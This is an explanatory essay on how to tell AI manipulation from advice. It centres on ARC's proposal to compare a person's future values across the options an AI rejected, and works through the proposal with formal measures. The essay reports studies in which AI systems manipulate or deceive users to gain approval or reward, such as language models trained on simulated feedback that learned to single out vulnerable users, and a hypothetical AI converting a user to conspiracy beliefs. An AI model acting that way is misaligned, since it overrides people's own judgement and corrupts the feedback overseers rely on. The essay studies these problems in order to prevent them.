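# Defining manipulation by how a person's values vary across an AI's rejected options

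## Why manipulation is hard to tell from advice

In AI research, manipulation usually means influencing a person's beliefs, wishes or values in a way that bypasses their own judgement. It matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, because an AI system can change what people want. Advice also changes what people want. A good teacher and a good cult recruiter both leave people caring about things they had never heard of. Nobody has yet written down a rule that allows advice but rules out manipulation. Some researchers have looked for one in the predictions an AI makes before it acts.

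### How a planning AI chooses

A planning AI lists the actions open to it, predicts what would follow from each, scores the predictions and takes the action with the best score. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, gives a toy version. The planner can give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia or withhold it. With the drug she lives with probability 0.9, without it with probability 0.3. A utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is, assigns 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. The score of an action *a* is its expected utility:

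EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum runs over all outcomes *o*, and P(o | a) is the probability of outcome *o* given action *a*. The sum is 0.9 for giving the drug and 0.3 for withholding it, so the planner gives the drug. The same logic applies to real plans, which are chains of acts, but the number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length, so a working system has to search them efficiently.

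*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a planner closer to something an engineer might build. It runs the SmartVault, an imaginary building whose AI guards a diamond. A learned predictor takes the camera's view and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show afterwards. People rate these predicted futures, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure runs the sequence that the model rates highest. Most of the sequences are too complicated for a human to follow, so people can judge them only by their results. The AI has made a prediction for every sequence it considered, including those it dropped. The sequences it compares are its option set, and the ones it does not take are its rejected options.

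### When the person is part of the outcome

A good enough predictor can foresee what the diamond's owner will think next year, just as it can foresee what a burglar will do. The owner's later opinions are then among the predicted consequences of the AI's actions, and some actions will change them more than others. If the AI's score depends on those opinions, it can raise its score by changing them.

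Stuart Armstrong argues in *Optimisation in manipulating humans* that an instruction to satisfy human preferences easily turns into "maximise *u* if the human agrees to maximise *u*", for every possible goal *u*. The AI then does best by getting the human to agree to whichever goal is easiest to score highly on. Armstrong imagines the human ending up as either a fanatic engineered to hold one convenient set of values or a yes-man who agrees to anything the AI suggests.

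Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a numerical example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. An AI can show conspiracy content to a man called Bob, or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown the content at −100, but once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates it at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is −100 after the first step, zero after the second and positive from the third onward, so over any longer run its best policy is to convert him. Most readers will find this objectionable, but the numbers alone don't show that it is wrong. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics, with a different story, can describe influence that looks welcome.

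An AI can learn to manipulate people without an explicit planner, because training can find manipulative strategies. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on the approval of simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to win that approval. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. The models are now old and the users were simulated, but training on user approval would create the same incentive with newer models and real users.

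### Values and plans

In an example from Yudkowsky, someone wants chocolate, so she wants to drive to the supermarket, so she puts her car keys in her pocket. Then she hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket, so she takes the keys out and orders a chocolate pizza. The news made her drop her plan and every subgoal that served it, but it didn't change her values, the things she ultimately cares about. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses "values" in much the same way, for deeper principles that guide a person across many situations, as opposed to shallow preferences that operate in one.

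Without this distinction, every news bulletin would count as manipulation. Max Harms, who has proposed penalising an AI for changing people's values, makes the distinction in the comments on Steven Byrnes's *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026). He thinks an AI may tell him that the store is closed, but should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering.

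The line between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means to something else is much less clear in real people than in the examples. English uses "want" for both. Someone may want to ban guns to reduce crime, and want to reduce crime to save lives, and it can take some work to find out what they want for its own sake. Yudkowsky concedes that people do not know their own values or where those values came from. So any test that compares a person's values has to identify values that the person could not simply report.

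### Asking the person, or forbidding influence altogether

Asking people afterwards whether they are glad they were influenced is not a reliable way to tell manipulation from advice, because the influence has shaped the person who answers. As Byrnes notes, a brainwashed person is by definition happy, in hindsight, about the brainwashing. The formal version of this test scores everything that happened by the values the person holds at the end. Carroll and colleagues (2024) call it "carte blanche" for influence, and in Bob's case it makes conversion the best policy even if the AI acts only once.

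Sharma and colleagues found similar evidence in real conversations. They used automatic classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did those in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. In one group of about fifty such cases, most users continued to hold those beliefs. In another group of about fifty, users had sent partners, relatives or exes messages that the AI had drafted or coached, and many immediately regretted it ("it wasn't me"). Conversations of this kind were rated well below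 average, though regret was often one of the signs used to identify them.

One would expect this contrast, because people who regretted a message could still judge it for themselves, while the believers had lost the part of their judgement that would have led them to object. The evidence is limited, since it concerns beliefs more than values and many of these users were actively seeking the validation they got. Still, it is evidence against relying on satisfaction surveys to catch manipulation.

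A person asked beforehand has not yet been influenced by the AI, but would have to foresee effects that nobody can foresee. Christiano and colleagues worry about influence that its target could not recognise as manipulation before or afterwards, such as a ten-second advertisement, one of many that the viewer has no reason to seek out or avoid.

Often the person has no settled view to consult. Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, imagines an ageing billionaire who is writing his will and asks his valet for the family photo albums. He will not get through them all, so whichever photos are on top will influence his opinion of his grandnephews. An honest valet can at least choose a representative selection. Then the billionaire decides to leave his money to charity instead. He has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, and he asks the valet to educate him. The valet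 could talk about administrative costs, animals, health, or the claims of the billionaire's own community. All of these are fair topics, and each would push the billionaire's values in a different direction.

Paul Christiano replied to Armstrong that the user can ask the AI what it is trying to achieve in a conversation, and tell it to stop if the answer is "to get you to believe X". Another commenter, Wei Dai, objected that an AI might be entirely honest and still have a skewed grasp of moral philosophy. The user could then ask every question, get true answers and end up convinced of something wrong. Dai also argued that a user with only a vague idea of how their values should develop leaves most of that choice to the AI. Dai seems right. Consent in advance is a prediction that one's later self will find the changes beneficial, as a commenter on Byrnes says of therapy, and some clients later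 decide that the therapist manipulated them.

Holding the AI to the person's earlier values also has a drawback. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a therapy chatbot that learns the initial preferences of its user, Charlie. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggest that Meta might ask users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and that a platform might also ask users whether they approve of a change after it has happened. These checks would catch crude manipulation, but a change that the user could not foresee and now endorses passes both.

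The remaining option is to forbid all influence. Carroll and colleagues observe that almost any AI in contact with people influences them, and a tutoring program that chooses the order of maths exercises is useless if it doesn't change its students' beliefs. The 2024 paper imposes the ban formally by requiring that a person's evaluations develop exactly as they would have without the AI. In most of its examples, doing nothing is then the only policy that counts as optimal. Byrnes argues that even true information can change what a person wants. He later allowed that this might be an overstatement, after Harms replied that learning a store is closed changes only a person's plan, but the pig stories could also be true information.

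A narrower ban on known dirty tricks does not work much better. Lies, threats and emotional abuse are easy to list, but Armstrong writes that no such list is ever complete if an AI can convince anyone of anything in a gentle and enjoyable hour of conversation. Someone can also manipulate people with true statements, for example by mentioning recent plane crashes to keep a traveller from flying.

### Four dimensions, and a doubt about definitions

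The 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues brought some order to the definitions then in circulation by sorting them along four dimensions:

- **Incentives.** An AI has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises its reward in training. Researchers can look for this by drawing a diagram of causes and checking whether a path runs from the AI's actions through the person to the reward. An incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, because the system may never learn to exploit it, and a system with random settings could in principle manipulate someone by sheer accident.
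- **Intent.** The system acts as if it had reasoned about how the behaviour serves an objective. On one definition that the paper reviews, an agent intends an action if it performed it, had alternatives, and expected none of them to do better. Checking this takes access to the agent's predictions and goals, which in a language model are buried. A definition without intent, on the other hand, would count accidents as manipulation.
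- **Covertness.** The person does not know how the AI is trying to change them. Someone who knows and agrees is being persuaded, and someone who knows and does not agree is being coerced. But people are ignorant of nearly everything about the systems they use, and it is unclear which part of that ignorance should count. Asking them whether a system changed them may also prompt them to say yes.
- **Harm.** An action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. This needs a judgement about what is good for people, which is politically fraught, and a picture of what would have happened otherwise.

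The dimensions still work well as a checklist, but they can't serve as a test because there is no agreed way to measure three of them, and judging the fourth, harm, requires already having an answer to much of what was in dispute.

Byrnes suspects that further work will never produce an exact definition of manipulation. He studies how to make a hypothetical AI modelled on the human brain safe, and he wanted a definition precise enough to build into its motives. He starts from the ordinary meaning of the word, which roughly involves tracing an action back to its source. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and they press it, people treat Bob as the source. But the tracing can only stop at a will that has no causes, and real decisions always have earlier causes. The better an AI can model a person, the less it will find in them that matches the ordinary idea. People also tend to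 call influence "counsel" when they approve of it and "manipulation" when they do not.

He then reviews the proposals he knows of, including an AI that is indifferent to what people conclude, and finds that none gives him what he needs. He currently guesses that manipulation has no exact definition, or at least none that would be useful in practice for alignment.

Several commenters thought this too pessimistic. Seth Herd agreed that there is no sharp line, but argued that people can judge for themselves and get decent results. Abram Demski proposed speaking of "legitimate" changes of mind, the kind a person would trust in advance. Many people know they would enjoy heroin and want more, but refuse it because they do not consider that change legitimate. He added that what makes a change legitimate is still a big question. John Wentworth argued indirectly that a definition exists. A mind that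 splits problems into subproblems must somehow stop the parts working on them from overwriting one another's goals, so a capable mind probably contains a working version of non-manipulation, even if nobody can yet say what it is.

Byrnes offers his conclusion as a guess, and he sets a demanding standard, because he needs a concept that a very capable AI could pursue without finding a way around it. A test that only identifies suspicious cases could meet a lower standard. Christiano and colleagues suggest looking at what the person would have come to value under each option the AI rejected. If the person would hold unusual values only under the action the AI chose, the influence is suspect, even when nobody can explain how it worked.

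## The original proposal: consult the selves that other options would have produced

Christiano, Cotra and Xu sketched this comparison in December 2021, in "Avoiding subtle manipulation", an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and most of it is about how to get an AI to tell people what it knows. They call the idea in the appendix their best guess at how to handle subtle manipulation, and they think it will take much more work to find out whether it is viable.

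### The paperclip advertisement

Their main example is a ten-second advertisement. A brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible carefully chose it. A viewer watches it and notices nothing odd. Five years later she concludes that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to producing them.

Suppose she has an AI whose task is to bring about whatever she would consider good after careful reflection. Her reflection has led her to value paperclips, so by that standard the advert led to an excellent outcome and the AI should help her. She will not complain, and if she reviews her five years of thinking, she will find no step that looks wrong. Her feedback therefore can't teach the AI to warn her about the advert or keep it from her.

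The proposal starts from the moment before she watched the advert, when many others could have filled those ten seconds. Since she has no idea how adverts affect her values, she doesn't much care which one she gets. If asked to hand her decisions over to her future self, she would be equally content whichever advert that self had seen. If all these future selves were asked about the paperclip future, nearly all would think it pretty bad, and only the one who saw the marketer's advert would be in favour. If the AI goes by their average opinion, the paperclip future scores poorly and the AI has no reason to steer towards it.

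Suppose there are 1,000 possible adverts, the converted self rates the paperclip future at +100, and each of the other 999 selves rates it at −10. If the AI asks only the self who lives in that future, the score is +100. If it averages over all 1,000, the score is (100 − 9,990) / 1,000, or about −9.9. But under a plain average, a convert fanatical enough to rate the future at +10,000 would outweigh everyone else. A majority vote would prevent this. The original proposal mentions averaging but does not commit to a rule.

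It is enough that the viewer ended up with something she would probably dislike, judged across all the worlds she had no reason to choose between beforehand. Nobody has to understand how the advert works, or even know that anyone manipulated her.

The argument assumes that subtle manipulation hardly ever happens by chance, because it requires searching through many possible actions for one with the right long-term effect. Ordinary adverts can still change people's values a little without upsetting the comparison. One viewer might become slightly fonder of travel and another slightly fonder of dogs, but these shifts go in different directions, and the other selves outvote each of them. A large shift towards one particular goal is different, because almost no randomly chosen advert would produce it. The more peculiar the goal, the better the premise holds. It is convincing for paperclips but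 less so for something like spending more money, which most adverts already encourage, so many of the other selves would have become spendthrifts too.

### Why the authors do not ask the AI

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" aims only at what it calls narrow elicitation, so it does not deal with manipulation by asking the AI whether it is manipulating anyone. Narrow elicitation means getting honest answers to questions that a person already understands, and only where the right answer would be clear to anyone who knew what was going on. Examples are whether the diamond is still in the room, and whether the man on camera is the same man as yesterday or an actor. The AI does not have to explain unfamiliar concepts, and it may attribute to chance whatever lies beyond the person's understanding.

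In one of their examples, Alice asks two questions of Bob, whose brain contains tiny machines. First she asks him for a random number between 1 and 10, and the machines tip him towards 7. The AI may call this randomness, because Alice had no better explanation herself. Then she asks him for the capital of France, and he says "Paris" because a machine has replaced the part of his brain that remembers such things. If the AI tells Alice that Bob learned the answer at school, it is plainly wrong, because Alice has an idea of how people come to know capitals and Bob's answer didn't come about that way.

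Subtle manipulation is more like the random number. The viewer has no idea why one advert among thousands should affect her opinion of paperclips five years later, so the effect looks like noise to her. She can use narrow elicitation to find out whether the happy people on her screen are really safe or everyone is dead, but not whether an effect she doesn't understand is an accident or part of a clever plan. Narrow elicitation would also miss a hypothetical virus that transforms a person's long-term values and leaves almost no short-term traces.

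An AI would need a more ambitious kind of honesty to report such things, and the authors doubt that the methods in their report could ever produce it. The appendix therefore also examines whether the narrow problem is still worth solving, which it is if comparing future selves can stop subtle manipulation. If only the more ambitious honesty can stop it, researchers may do better to drop the narrow methods and look for ones that could produce that honesty.

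### A chain of future selves

The comparison needs future selves whose opinions are worth having. These come from another appendix, which describes how a powerful AI could take its goals from people who do not yet know what they want. Nobody today can judge a distant future that depends on ideas nobody has had yet, but people can usually judge tomorrow and leave the day after to the person they will be by then.

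In the simplest version, which assumes a world without chance, the procedure runs like this:

1. The AI considers a set of actions and predicts the world that each would lead to. Most of these worlds contain a version of the user as she will be tomorrow.
2. The user questions the AI about these versions of herself and picks the one whose decisions she would trust most. If the AI locks the door, say, she gets fed, and if it leaves the door unlocked she misses a meal. She would probably pick the self who ate.
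3. That future self picks a successor from the same set of worlds, the successor picks another, and so on for a long time. None of these people exist yet, so the AI has to predict what they would choose.
4. The AI chooses its action by predicting how much the last person in the chain would like it.

The user may pick someone other than herself if she is about to die, or if she thinks another person, or even a machine, would decide more wisely.

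Each link in the chain can introduce a small mistake, and over a long chain these mistakes could add up to a terrible outcome. The reply given in the original proposal is that ordinary life carries the same risk, since people already make choices that affect who they will be tomorrow and then rely on that person to carry on. This seems fair, but the proposal also depends on several large assumptions. An AI must be able to keep people safe and fairly happy while it pursues complicated plans, people must accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for them to make up their minds, and everyone in the chain must be basically reasonable. However, the AI only has to protect people and gather influence that they can use once they have decided what they want, so it does not have to foresee what they will want in the distant future.

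Christiano had published a scheme of this kind in 2012. In the comments under ARC's announcement of the report, Wei Dai asked him what the new one was meant to fix. Christiano replied that the old scheme defined the AI's goal as the output of a program that would have to run for an extremely long time. An AI might be able to acquire power but still be unable to reason about anything so abstract. The old scheme also relied on hypothetical humans very unlike real ones. The new one relies on predictions about people who live in the real world under their AI's protection, which should be easier for an AI to make.

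Dai was not sure that it would. He wrote that an AI that seeks power only needs to predict likely futures, while the chain might run through very unlikely ones. Christiano answered that he wanted to delegate only to people very similar to those who will actually exist, and that the AI would reason about them abstractly, without predicting their statements in detail.

Dai's worry applies even more strongly to the manipulation test, because the test needs predictions about options that the AI does not take. A planner may drop an advert as soon as it is clear that the advert will sell no paperclips, and it may then have almost no prediction of what the viewer would have thought five years later. The authors suppose that an AI would fill such gaps with the same rules of thumb it uses to plan, and leave a careful analysis for another time.

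The chain also gives a manipulator more to gain, because a nudge at an early link passes to everyone who comes after. At each link the person can check whether her successor has eaten or been shot, but she can't check whether a clever talker has led the successor to a position that she would not really endorse. When several possible successors look equally good to her, the AI should go by what they would conclude on average, so that it gains little by steering her towards the one who suits it.

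### Why the judge must not live in the world being judged

The manipulator in the advert example is an outsider, but an AI that scores its plans by how pleased future people will be also has an incentive to manipulate them, as it had with Bob. Making money for its user in a competitive economy is hard, and changing her so that she is thrilled with whatever she gets may be much easier. Christiano and colleagues therefore want someone other than a world's inhabitants to evaluate it. The AI could still make the inhabitants enthusiastic, but this would not raise its score, because the score doesn't depend on their evaluations.

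The authors credit this idea to earlier work on reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) studies agents that learn their goals from feedback they might themselves corrupt. If the feedback is a single number about the present situation, the agent can't use it to tell a good situation from a bad one that looks good. For example, an agent that has shut off its cameras sees no dirt, and may get a high reward for a filthy room. Feedback is "decoupled" when it tells the agent about other situations, past, future or imaginary. The agent can then learn that shutting off the cameras is bad without ever having done it, and can check what it learns in one situation against what it learns in others.

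With rich enough decoupled feedback, an agent can infer the true goal even if some of the feedback is corrupt. But Everitt and Hutter point out that an agent might feed corrupt data into the learning process for long enough to make it learn the wrong goal, and they conclude that decoupling may not be enough on its own.

In the paperclip case, a self who did not see the advert judges the world in which she did. She learns about that world by asking the AI for its predictions. The authors acknowledge the complication that she may have different preferences from everyone who lives there.

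The result also depends on what she asks. If she only asks the inhabitants whether they are happy with their lives, they will say they are delighted, and the manipulation will have worked. She has to look at the world for herself. Anyone can see that a world full of paperclips is bad, but it would be much harder to judge a world that looks like flourishing in which someone has quietly altered what people care about. The proposal relies on the hope that people further along the chain will have learned enough to tell the difference.

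She also needs the AI to describe the other world truthfully, which the appendix takes for granted. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. In the paper's example, an AI answers questions about weather reports. Its developers can check what it says about temperature and rainfall, but they have no measurements of sunshine. An AI that does well on the questions they can check may report what it believes about the sunshine, or it may have learned to give whatever answer an evaluator would accept as true.

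This does not rule out methods that look inside the AI, or methods that usually work but are not guaranteed to. But the dishonest kind of AI would make the comparison useless, because it would give every future self an account of the paperclip world that she would believe, and they could all approve of a world that does not exist.

### Which adverts the comparison covers

The phrase "the other adverts she might have seen" is ambiguous, and Dai at first took it in the unintended sense. He pictured possible worlds with different unaligned AIs in them, each promoting its own goal. If most of these AIs agreed to adopt a weighted average of their goals, most of the future selves would have seen adverts for the same merged goal, so a self who had come to share it would not look unusual. Dai added that the test itself would give the AIs an extra reason to make this deal.

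Christiano first answered a different question, about several manipulators acting at once, and then noticed the misunderstanding. He meant to compare the adverts that a single AI considered before choosing the paperclip advert, rather than different values that the AI might have had. The AI rejected the other adverts because it realised they would not make the viewer love paperclips.

On Dai's reading, every self in the comparison might have been manipulated by someone, and the average would blend the manipulators' goals. On Christiano's reading, the AI and its goal stay fixed and only the advert changes. The AI rejected the other adverts because they did not work, so the selves who saw them mostly have not been converted to anything. A manipulator's search for the one effective advert therefore also produces the ineffective ones that the test needs for comparison. How well this works in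 practice depends on which options are listed and whether other manipulators are active. The authors were unsure how to handle decisions made by anyone other than the AI.

### Good arguments get filtered out too

Once Dai understood the proposal, he asked why it would not filter out good arguments for changing one's values along with the bad ones. A friend might tell the viewer something true and important that changes what she cares about. If nothing else she could have heard would have changed her values in that way, she is as much an outlier as the paperclip convert.

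Christiano conceded the point. If all goes well, he wrote, the method filters out anything that significantly changes a person's values unless she specifically wants it. It allows food because people definitely prefer food to a random arrangement of atoms they could also eat. It likewise allows the arguments she wants to hear from a friend, but if she can't tell whether the friend is helping or manipulating her, he wrote, the method won't show her which.

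He said people in that position could split up and reflect separately until they are wise enough to judge whom to listen to, or deal only with people they trust. They could also commit early to doing without powerful AI advisers, though he thought the time for such commitments was quickly running out. He doubted that any single mechanism would solve both this problem and the one his report was about. Dai replied that the appendix had led him to expect something more ambitious, and suggested clarifying that the scheme does not both block manipulation and let helpful arguments through.

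This is a large concession, because the comparison blocks large changes of values that nobody asked for without separating advice from manipulation, which was the original difficulty. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the AI is for. Christiano and colleagues have in mind an AI that guards people while they work out their values at their own pace, which it can do without changing anyone's mind about ethics. The restriction would hinder a tutor or an adviser much more.

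The proposal also depends heavily on what people want in advance. Armstrong's billionaire wants his valet to educate him about charity, so the education itself is allowed, but he has no opinion about the syllabus. The AI would have to consider all the syllabuses he would be equally happy with and go by what his future selves would conclude on the whole. This would usefully stop a valet with a favourite cause from picking lessons to suit it. But if only one syllabus contained a decisive argument, the billionaire's other selves would outvote the one who had heard it.

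### What was left open, and the 2026 restatement

The authors list several gaps in the proposal. Because the real world involves chance, each person in the chain has to choose between probability distributions over successors, and the procedure needs a way to combine the opinions of all the successors who might result. The authors think this is solvable but not straightforward. Some future selves will be in a bad position and wish the AI had decided differently much earlier, and a good procedure should account for that. The AI would also have to answer questions such as what the user would say next week if it took one action now and another later. The authors are unsure whether this is reasonable to ask, but they note that any AI with long-range plans has to consider such questions at least implicitly. They also admit that an unusual outcome is sometimes the healthy one, for instance if people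 can only think clearly in the atmosphere they evolved in and the AI has considered many other atmospheres.

In the discussion of the report, Charlie Steiner objected to its reliance on human judgement. He argued that people sometimes make catastrophic judgements, and that an AI searching for plans people will approve of may push towards the limits of what they can judge. Another commenter, Ramana Kumar, thought that the way people's beliefs depend on how they came to hold them was a real problem, but one that had been deliberately left for later in the report. Christiano had pointed to the appendix as an explanation of how things could go well even if an AI leaves ambiguous questions unanswered, and he granted that many reasonable objections to it remained.

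Byrnes did not discuss the appendix in his 2026 survey of proposals. A commenter on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* brought it up and, with low confidence, restated it as a rule. Each action open to the AI would result in a long-term future self of the person, and the AI takes an action if and only if these selves, on aggregate, like it. In the paperclip case, most of the selves ask the AI what the world would look like if it had shown the advert. The AI honestly answers that the world would be full of paperclips. They hate the idea, so the AI does not show the advert.

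The restatement makes it clearer than the original does that the user decides how to combine the opinions, and that she may leave out selves who hold crazy beliefs or who have been through something that was unambiguously not fine. This would remove victims of torture or crude brainwashing from the vote, and also the fanatic in the made-up numbers if her beliefs are crazy enough. It would not remove selves whose manipulation nobody can recognise, so the other selves still have to outvote them.

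The commenter also thought the rule offered a way around Byrnes's difficulty with wills that have no causes. Under the rule, the AI is the one with a choice, and people count as empowered if the AI does things they would like fairly robustly, including in the worlds where it acted differently. The commenter admitted that this might not feel like empowerment to the people involved. Someone in the chosen world may badly want the AI to do something and find that it will not, because too many of the people she might have been are against it.

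The commenter guessed that the proposal is "quite cursed" and would give garbage results with extremely intelligent AIs if people only ever delegated to future humans. It might still be fine in practice, because people somewhere along the chain could hand over to an AI that really is aligned. The proposal gives people time to build such an AI, and it only helps if they succeed before it breaks down. The commenter also recalled that Lukas Finnveden, after more thought, came to believe that the problem was harder than it had seemed and that the sketch in the appendix would not be enough.

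Some of the difficulty arises because neither version specifies how to weight each action before combining the opinions, or how to combine them. The weights can decide the result in the commenter's other example, about experiences that change how much a person cares about cats and dogs. The average in the original and the aggregate in the restatement are both placeholders for a method of combining the opinions.

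## Writing the test as a formula

Christiano and colleagues described their comparison in words. To run it, an AI would need a prediction of the person's later values for each option, and a rule for turning those predictions into a number. The prediction, written P(V | a), gives a probability to every set of values V that the person might hold after action *a*. The rule could take at least four forms (spread, outlier distance, mutual information and channel capacity), which give different results even in very simple cases.

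All four measures are reconstructions when applied to a person's values. Outlier distance, mutual information and channel capacity have published counterparts in research on robots and game-playing agents, where they measure influence on an object's position or another agent's next move. Spread simply measures how much the future selves differ. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, August 2026) models an AI that can only give advice, and still leaves to future work how to define and measure drift in what the person wants.

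Even P(V | a) is not a standard object. Carroll and colleagues use models that contain something close to it, a function that predicts a person's next "cognitive state" from the current one and the AI's action. But a cognitive state includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Someone would have to separate out the values first, because otherwise a viewer whose mood improved would count as having new values.

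Suppose this is done, and an AI can show a viewer any one of 100 adverts. Ninety-nine of them would leave the weight she puts on paperclips at 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other would raise it to 0.91. The AI predicts each advert's effect exactly.

### Spread and outlier distance

Write v(a) for the average value of V under P(V | a), and m for the mean of v(a) over all *n* options. Spread is then the standard deviation:

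spread = √( (1/n) × Σ (v(a) − m)² )

In the example, m is (99 × 0.01 + 0.91) / 100 = 0.019, and the spread is about 0.09. The spread is the same whether the AI shows a harmless advert or the paperclip advert, because it is a property of the decision situation.

Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) found the same feature with robots in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*. Their example is a robot arm that is close to an object and moves away from it. The object stays put, but a different movement would have pushed it, so predicting where it ends up requires knowing what the arm did. By that standard, moving away causes the object's position as much as pushing does. They conclude that comparing actions can show whether an agent has influence in a situation, but can't identify individual actions as causes.

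Outlier distance does single out an action:

outlier distance of a = | v(a) − m |

It is 0.891 for the paperclip advert and 0.009 for each of the others. Of the four readings, it is closest to the original proposal, in which one self is unlike the rest.

A plain subtraction works only if a single number describes the person's values. For anything richer, one can measure how far the whole prediction P(V | a) lies from the average prediction P(V). The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

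D(a) = Σ P(v | a) × log₂( P(v | a) / P(v) )

The sum runs over all possible values *v*, and the result is in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The paperclip advert scores log₂(1/0.01), or about 6.6 bits, and each ordinary advert scores about 0.014 bits.

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) used this formula on AI agents that gather apples in two simple games. Each agent worked out how another agent would respond to the action it took, compared that with the average response to the actions it might have taken, and received a reward for a large difference. A large difference would count against the AI in a test for manipulation, but in these games the agents rewarded for it collected more apples as a group. One of them learned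 to move only when apples had appeared, so the others could tell from its movements that there were apples they could not see.

The researchers acknowledge that an agent might also influence others in uncooperative ways. They argue that this isn't a danger when the agent influences others through messages, because a listener trained only on its own reward will ignore any message that doesn't help it. The argument depends on the listener's reward staying fixed. When a viewer's values change, her standard for what counts as helpful changes too, so ignoring unhelpful messages doesn't protect her.

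### Mutual information and channel capacity

Mutual information is the average of D(a) over the options, weighted by how often the AI would choose each:

I(A; V) = Σ p(a) × D(a)

The formula measures how much, on average, an observer would learn about which advert the viewer had seen from her later values. If the AI is equally likely to choose each advert, the average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits. In 99 cases out of 100, the viewer does not care about paperclips, and the observer learns only that she did not see one particular advert.

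Seitzer and colleagues measure influence in this way. Their program learns from data to predict the effects of actions, samples some actions at random, averages the predictions, and computes how far each prediction lies from the average. In a simulated task where an arm picks up objects, this identified moments of influence much better than checking whether the arm and the object were touching. Sampling is riskier with adverts, because an AI that samples ten times from the 100 adverts will miss the paperclip advert about nine times in ten, and its estimate will then be zero.

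Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing could produce:

C = max over p(a) of I(A; V)

In the example, the AI reaches the maximum by showing the paperclip advert half the time. Someone who knew the viewer's later values could then tell whether she had seen that advert, and both answers are equally likely, so the capacity is 1 bit. AI researchers call this quantity empowerment when it measures an agent's influence on its own surroundings. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes it informally as the logarithm of the effective number of outcomes an agent can bring about. The adverts have two possible outcomes, which gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

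Jung and colleagues give almost the same example, in which one of 100 actions has a different result from the rest. Uniform choice gives about 0.05 nats, while the capacity is about 0.69 nats (a nat is roughly 1.44 bits). They use it to show that uniform choice can badly understate what an agent can do. Capacity can overstate what the agent actually does because, as *Empowerment* (2013) points out, the way of choosing that reaches the maximum is not the way the agent really behaves. A capacity of 1 bit means the AI could decide whether the viewer comes to love paperclips, even if it never shows her that advert.

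| Reading | AI shows the paperclip advert | AI shows an ordinary advert |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Outlier distance | 0.891 | 0.009 |
| Mutual information, uniform choice | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Channel capacity | 1 bit | 1 bit |

### Why the readings disagree

The measures disagree partly because some depend on how rare the paperclip advert is on the list. Adding more ordinary adverts, even near-copies of one another, would lower the spread and the mutual information. The capacity would stay at 1 bit, and the paperclip advert's outlier distance would barely change.

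The readings also differ in how much the size of a change matters. Suppose the odd advert raised the weight on paperclips only from 0.01 to 0.02. Its outlier distance would fall from 0.891 to about 0.01, and the spread would fall to 0.001. Mutual information and capacity would not change, because an observer with exact measurements could still tell the two kinds of viewer apart. Jung and colleagues met a similar problem in simulations without randomness, where empowerment is always at its maximum because every action leads somewhere slightly different, so they added a little noise. Predictions about a person's values would already be noisy enough to hide small shifts, so the result would depend partly on how good the AI is at predicting people.

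Averages can hide an effect completely. Suppose one political advert leaves every viewer at 0.5, and another for the same cause sends half its viewers to 0 and half to 1. Both averages are 0.5, so the spread is zero, and so is the outlier distance if it compares averages. But the mutual information under uniform choice is one bit, because you can tell from any viewer's later position which advert she saw. A test on the whole distribution would therefore catch a polarising campaign that a test on averages would miss.

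It is less obvious whose probabilities to use as weights. Jaques and colleagues weight each alternative action by how likely the agent was to take it. This would be a serious mistake in a test of manipulation, because an AI that always shows the paperclip advert would only be compared with itself. The average would be 0.91, and the outlier distance and mutual information would both be zero. *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (2019), a study of how AI agents learn to communicate, describes the same problem. If one agent almost always says "u", the mutual information between it and a second agent is close to zero, even if the second always repeats what it hears. The study's solution is to give the listener messages drawn uniformly, regardless of what the speaker would have said.

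All of these numbers also depend on what counts as one action. Oberman's model shows how influence can build up without any single message standing out. In the model, a person follows the advice with some probability and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. That probability rises when messages flatter her or encourage dependence. If such a message recommends what she was already going to do, a check on how far each message moves her would detect no effect, even though the adviser's power over her later decisions grows. In Oberman's worked example, an adviser rewarded for approval does best by answering plainly when a session lasts fifteen rounds, but by cultivating reliance when it lasts sixteen.

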